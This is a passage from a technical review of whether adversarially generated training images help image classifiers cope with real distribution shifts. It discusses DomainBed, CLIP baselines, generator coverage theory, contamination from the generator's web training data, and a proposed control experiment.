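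The designer should not use the target images to choose settings, write prompts or decide when to stop training. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 63.7%, so picking it produces an apparent gain of nearly four points even though all the settings are equally accurate. Yu and colleagues warn about this kind of selection in their survey.

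A separate domain used only for tuning avoids the problem. Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours, contains images from several hospitals. Robey tuned his Camelyon17 classifiers on images from a hospital that was in neither the training set nor the test set.

The no-feedback control has to run on the same real shift, because a search that helps with digits or scripted corruptions may not help elsewhere. The versions being compared also need equal budgets of images and computing. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steering a diffusion model towards images for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain took 1.82 times as long per image as ordinary generation, so the time needed for 130,000 steered images would produce about 237,000 ordinary ones.

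Finally, the results should cover each target as well as the average, since one easy target can produce most of the average gain. The table applies these requirements to the main methods. "Images only" means the compared versions used similar numbers of generated images, but the search took extra computing.

| Method | Real shift kept out of design and tuning | No-feedback control | Equal budget | Results for each target |
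|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Partly: two of four digit targets are real | No | No | Yes |
| ALT | Yes, on Office-Home | Digits only | Images only | Yes |
| AdA | Partly: mostly scripted corruptions | Close: DeepAugment | No | Yes |
| L2D | Unclear | Yes, on PACS photographs | Images only | Yes |
| Tripathi and colleagues' compositing | No real shift | Yes | Images only | Not applicable |
| Shetty and colleagues' repainting | Unclear | Close: object swaps | No | Yes |
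| Wong and Kolter's learned sets | No: generator trained on the same variation | Yes | Images only | Partly |
| Robey and colleagues' MRT and MAT | No: generator saw unlabelled target images | Yes | Images only | Yes |
| Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN search | Unclear | No | No | One target |
| Yeo and colleagues' prompt search | No: guidance used iWildCam target photographs | Depth only | Images only | Depth only |
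| PAPT++ | Unclear: generator may know the styles | Yes, on PACS and VLCS | Nearly | By source domain |

No method meets all four requirements. ALT's Office-Home test is clean, but its search was ablated only on digits. PAPT++ has a better control than its comparison with PAPT, but Stable Diffusion may have been trained on pictures much like PAPT++'s target images. Yeo and colleagues tested random prompts for depth estimation, where the search added almost nothing on Replica, but they didn't test random prompts for iWildCam.

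### ERM was hard to beat

Independent comparisons of training methods have been discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) pointed out that earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings. They built DomainBed, which tested nine methods on the same seven datasets with three ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the specialised methods. In the 2021 version, they reported that no method in DomainBed beat ERM by more than one point under equal conditions.

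In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic shifts, such as noise and simulated weather, often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Most techniques did not help with natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the performance gap.

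Researchers now often start from networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which has changed the first result. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) applied DomainBed's procedure to five datasets, starting from a version of CLIP. They also split the test images by how well CLIP's image vector matched its vector for the correct label before further training. They set aside images with very low match scores, which were often mislabeled, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text.

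The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a classifier that also trained on labelled images from the target domain.

| Test images | CLIP without further training | ERM | Best method | Trained on the target too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 71.5 | 65.5 | 78.1 | 86.8 |
| Images CLIP already matched well | 79.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Images CLIP matched poorly | 48.1 | 47.0 | 57.2 | 75.8 |
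| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 33.2 | 39.0 | 58.5 | 92.4 |

The best method now beats ERM by 12.6 points, up from one. ERM does worse than CLIP without further training, which suggests that ordinary training erases some of what CLIP learned. The successful methods keep the network's weights close to their starting values or average them during training, much as Cho and Chunara did with random edits. None of these methods uses an image generator, so a generator would have to improve on them to be worth using.

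The gains also depend on how well CLIP already matched the images. On those it matched poorly, the best method is still almost 19 points behind a classifier trained on the target, compared with about 6 points on those it matched well. On camera traps, the most practical shift in the collection, the gap is 34 points.

### Several shifts at once

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Their study is the broadest independent test of adversarial image generation so far. It includes ADA, its later variant ME-ADA, and L2D, but not ALT or any method built on a diffusion model.

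Most of the shifts are controlled. In dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, the classifier has to name the shape, while the object's colour, its size and the background colour can vary. Jeon and colleagues created three kinds of problem by choosing which images to train on:

- A spurious correlation makes nearly all squares red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. Only 1% of the training images break the pattern.
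- A low-data shift makes one value of an attribute, such as red, rare in training.
- An unseen shift leaves a value out of training altogether.

They also combined these, for example by tying shape to object colour while removing one background colour. Every combination of attributes was equally common in the test set. Using different attributes for each problem gave 33 cases for each of five datasets, or 165 in total. The remaining three pairs came from the WILDS datasets iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW, which contains satellite images from different regions and years.

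The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Pretrained" networks started from weights learned on ImageNet. All the methods except the vision transformer used a ResNet-18.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Plain vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
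| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| ADA | 63.0 | 80.2 | 52.9 | 69.7 |
| ME-ADA | 62.4 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |

For networks trained from scratch, RandAugment gained 9 points on the controlled shifts and lost 2 on WILDS, while L2D gained 4 and lost about 1. The losses are within the reported uncertainty of about two points, but neither method showed a gain on WILDS. Jeon and colleagues conclude that hand-designed edits work best overall on both kinds of data. Their averages for WILDS without pretraining do not support this, since four recipes using such edits averaged 51.2%, below the plain ResNet-18's 53.9%.

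Pretraining raised the plain ResNet-18's score on WILDS by 7.7 points, and ADA then added another 8.1. ADA's pixel search did nearly as well as AutoAugment on WILDS, although it had slightly reduced accuracy on the controlled shifts. This is encouraging for adversarial training, and it shows that results on controlled shifts can be a poor guide to results on real ones. But Jeon and colleagues did not test random pixel changes of the same size, so the gain may not come from the search. The WILDS averages also combine results on animals, tumours and satellite images, so a method could raise the average by helping with one while harming another.

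A spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding other shifts to it barely lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift usually helped with the others too. But Ye and colleagues had found that most methods beat ERM on at most one kind. The two studies created their shifts differently, so the disagreement may be due to the datasets as much as the methods.

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven large pretrained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without training them on the task. These averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on WILDS. GPT-4o did best on WILDS, at 45.2%. On Camelyon17, which has two classes, CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The scores are a poor guide to current models, because all seven models date from 2024 or earlier and results varied by up to 37 points with the wording of the question. Still, they show that a model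 can do well on faces and simple shapes but poorly on specialised images.

### When the generated images miss the real ones

In theory, a gain may fail to carry over if the generator cannot produce everything that occurs in reality. Odunlami and colleagues' results depend on this condition. They study a two-class classifier trained on generated images and used on real ones, assuming that an image's correct label does not depend on whether the image is generated or real.

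Let $p_r$ and $p_g$ be the densities of real and generated images, and suppose that $p_r(x)\le C\,p_g(x)$ everywhere. No kind of image is then more than $C$ times as common in reality as in the generator's output. Write $h^*$ for the best possible classifier, and $w(x)$ for the extra chance of a mistake when a classifier $h$ disagrees with it on image $x$. The excess error of $h$ on real images, meaning its error beyond that of $h^*$, satisfies

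$$\int w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne h^*(x)\}\,p_r(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\int w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne h^*(x)\}\,p_g(x)\,dx.$$

The integral on the right is the excess error on generated images. If that is 1% and $C$ is 5, the excess error on real images cannot be more than 5%. Odunlami and colleagues use this condition to prove that training on $n$ generated images works about as well as training on $n$ real ones, up to a constant factor. In both cases the excess error is at most of order

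$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{A}{\sqrt n}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the network's best achievable predictions are from the true label probabilities, and $A$ depends on the network and the required confidence. A weaker form of the condition lets the density ratio grow very large in places, at the price of slower learning.

The guarantee fails if the generator never produces some kinds of real images. Suppose it produces nothing like 30% of real photographs. A flexible enough classifier can then label every generated image correctly and still get all of that 30% wrong. Generating more images would not expose the problem, because this classifier and a good one would give the same answers on all of them. Odunlami and colleagues built the extreme case, in which the generator misses the whole real distribution and the classifier gets almost every real image wrong.

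An adversarial search can help with the missing 30% only if it leads the generator there.

A limit on how abruptly the classifier can change its mind restores a guarantee. Let $f(x)$ be its score for an image, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $f^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of the classes. Suppose that $f$ and $f^*$ change by at most $L_f$ and $L^*$ per unit of distance. If the classifier is right about a generated image $x$, neither score can change sign within the distance

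$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

For example, if $f(x)=4$, $L_f=2$, $f^*(x)=6$ and $L^*=1$, the classifier agrees with the best possible one on every image within a distance of 2 from $x$. Its excess error on real images is at most the probability that a real image falls outside all such neighbourhoods. A generator therefore only has to produce images close to the real ones, but they must be closer if the class is ambiguous or the classifier is unsure. For deep networks, the neighbourhoods may be tiny.

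In simulations with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the generated points away from the real ones. Moving them across the boundary between the classes reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Moving them along the boundary did much less harm, and typical classifiers still did better than guessing after the two sets stopped overlapping. The direction of a coverage gap relative to the classes therefore matters more than its size. At one distance across the boundary, some training runs reached the best possible error while others did no better than chance, although they differed only in their random starting points and samples.

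The image experiment used 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned all 10,400, and four recent generators produced new pictures from the captions. Three produced the full set, and the fourth produced only 1,000. A network could distinguish the real pictures from the generated ones with nearly perfect accuracy, even though the captions matched their content. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two sets hardly overlap.

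Odunlami and colleagues produced their extreme classifier by training it on correct labels for generated pictures and swapped labels for real ones, which no designer would do. For a more typical case, they trained 90 network designs from 14 families on generated pictures alone. With the most predictive generator, errors on generated pictures accounted for up to 92% of the variation in errors on real ones. The theory gives no reason to expect such a close relationship, so the relationship probably comes from the kinds of patterns that neural networks tend to learn. Most adversarial methods have an advantage over these networks because they also train on real images from the source domain.

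### Generated images on ImageNet's variants

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* tests classifiers on several real shifts. Its generator responds to the classifier's uncertainty instead of its loss, so the results are evidence about classifier feedback in general. The classifiers trained only on generated images, although 50,000 real validation photographs were used to decide when to generate more.

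The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings and other artistic versions of the classes.

| Training images | Ordinary ImageNet | V2 | A | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6 | 70.9 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 44.6 |
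| 64 million generated without feedback | 54.0 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 32.4 | 52.5 |
| 9.1 million generated with feedback | 55.1 | 49.3 | 13.4 | 36.0 | 57.2 |

Feedback appears to help slightly more under shift than on ordinary photographs, with gains of 3 to 5 points compared with about 1, but the figures without feedback come from a separate project with a different training budget. In a 100-class version, feedback was ahead by 17 points on ImageNet-R but behind by 6 on ImageNet-V2, again compared with another project.

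In a fairer comparison within the project, with equal numbers of training steps, 640,000 images generated with feedback outperformed 13 million generated without it, but the published comparison covers only ordinary ImageNet photographs. Another experiment, with 100 classes, replaced steering with selection by generating up to 2.4 million images and keeping the 130,000 that the classifier was least sure about. Steering achieved similar accuracy with about a fifth of the computation. Accuracy fell with both approaches when they favoured uncertain images too strongly.

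The contrast between real and generated training images is more striking than the effect of feedback. Classifiers trained on generated images do far worse on photographs, including the difficult ones in ImageNet-A, than those trained on real images, but they do better on artwork, even without feedback. CNS-Bench's images also improved accuracy on ImageNet-R without any adversarial search. An obvious explanation is that Stable Diffusion was trained on a lot of artwork, while ImageNet is mostly photographs.

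### What the generator has already seen

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much artwork a web-scale collection contains (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They used a version of LAION-400M, a set of captioned pictures from the web, that has about 200 million pictures after near-duplicates are removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand, then trained networks to separate photographs from "renditions" such as paintings, sketches and clip art. At a strict setting, at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions. A looser setting gave 13.9%. The figures for ImageNet's training set were 0.4% and 1.2%.

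They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million pictures, and tested them on cleaned-up sets of photographs and renditions. The model trained only on photographs scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8% and barely changed the photograph score. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came from training on those styles.

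Removing copies of the test images does not solve this, because a classifier that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may still have seen many other sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of an earlier dataset consisted of renditions, even though the dataset left out pictures that closely resembled those in the standard test sets.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on more varied domains helped CLIP with unseen clip art and sketches, but how much a domain helped depended on its relation to the test domain. Teterwak and colleagues found that CLIP already matched most clip art well in DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and artwork. They suggest that this is because clip art is so common on the web.

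Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same project that presumably includes many paintings, cartoons and sketches. When PAPT++ trains a classifier on photographs and tests it on PACS sketches, the sketch domain is new to the classifier but probably not to the generator. The generator may also have been trained on some of the exact test images. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* acknowledges that its diffusion model may have trained on images from ImageNet and COCO.

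This problem is older than text-to-image models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) tested classifiers initialized with ImageNet weights. When the target domain was PACS photographs, freezing those weights and training only a final layer worked better than retraining the whole network. The target was apparently closer to ImageNet than to the source domains. The paper recommends training from scratch as the safest test, but that is no longer enough when a diffusion model generates training images, because those images reflect the generator's own pretraining.

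### Is the generator's knowledge a fair advantage?

A designer who wants a classifier that works on sketches has good reason not to care where the improvement comes from. Stable Diffusion can be downloaded, and generating sketches with it is as legitimate as starting from ImageNet weights. If the designer can use the same generator when building the real system, what the generator learned in training is part of the method, and on this view a test should not exclude it.

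That reply is a reason to use the generator, but not to credit the adversarial search with the gain. It also calls for a stronger baseline than ERM on a small source domain, because someone who can use a web-trained generator can usually use a web-trained classifier too. The generator has to improve on CLIP and on the best ways of fine-tuning it.

Another option is to train on the web pictures directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* searched LAION-2B for pictures whose captions contained a class name, or whose CLIP vectors were close to a description of the class. After removing any that duplicated the test images, it compared these with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. On aircraft models, a classifier using CLIP's features was 64.9% accurate before further training. Training on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, while training on the same number of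 retrieved pictures raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved pictures matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks, but none of the tasks tested a distribution shift.

This result is not surprising, because a generator cannot contain more information about its training data than the data themselves. Generation could still be useful for combinations that the web lacks, which the paper suggests as future work, and an adversarial search is one way to find them. It could also be useful when a generator's training data are private, because retrieval is then impossible.

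The argument from availability is weakest where the web has few relevant images. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images unlike any in LAION, in which case a gain on sketches is poor evidence that the generator will help with those images.

### Separating the knowledge from the search

The search may work only when the generator has already learned the target style, and a no-feedback control cannot test this. Testing it would require two generators, one trained only on photographs and one trained on photographs and artwork, each run with and without the search. The figures below are invented accuracies on sketches for a classifier that scores 47% without generated images.

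| Generator's training data | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 50 | 53 |
| Photographs and artwork | 66 | 67 |

Most of the last cell's 20-point gain over ordinary training comes from training the generator on artwork, which adds 16 points with the search off. The search adds only 1 point for the generator trained on artwork and 3 for the other, so crediting the whole gain to adversarial generation would overstate its effect. If the search helped only the generator trained on artwork, it would be selecting from styles that the generator had already learned, and there would be little reason to expect a gain on an unfamiliar kind of image.

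Both generators would have to be the same size and train on the same number of pictures, as the CLIP models did in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison. The 57 million photographs from that comparison could supply the top row. Stable Diffusion's text encoder would need replacing, because it comes from a CLIP model that trained on web pictures. Any filter or reference score based on a web-trained network would also need replacing, since it could favour images in the target style.

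Training two text-to-image models takes a lot of compute, and a test with a smaller generator would take less. In one Camelyon17 experiment, Robey used a generator trained only on images from the training hospitals, and in others he replaced it with standard random edits. He used the generator to keep predictions consistent, not to search for hard images. Running the experiment with and without such a search would test the search on a real shift, with a separate hospital for tuning and no artwork or other web pictures in the generator's training data.
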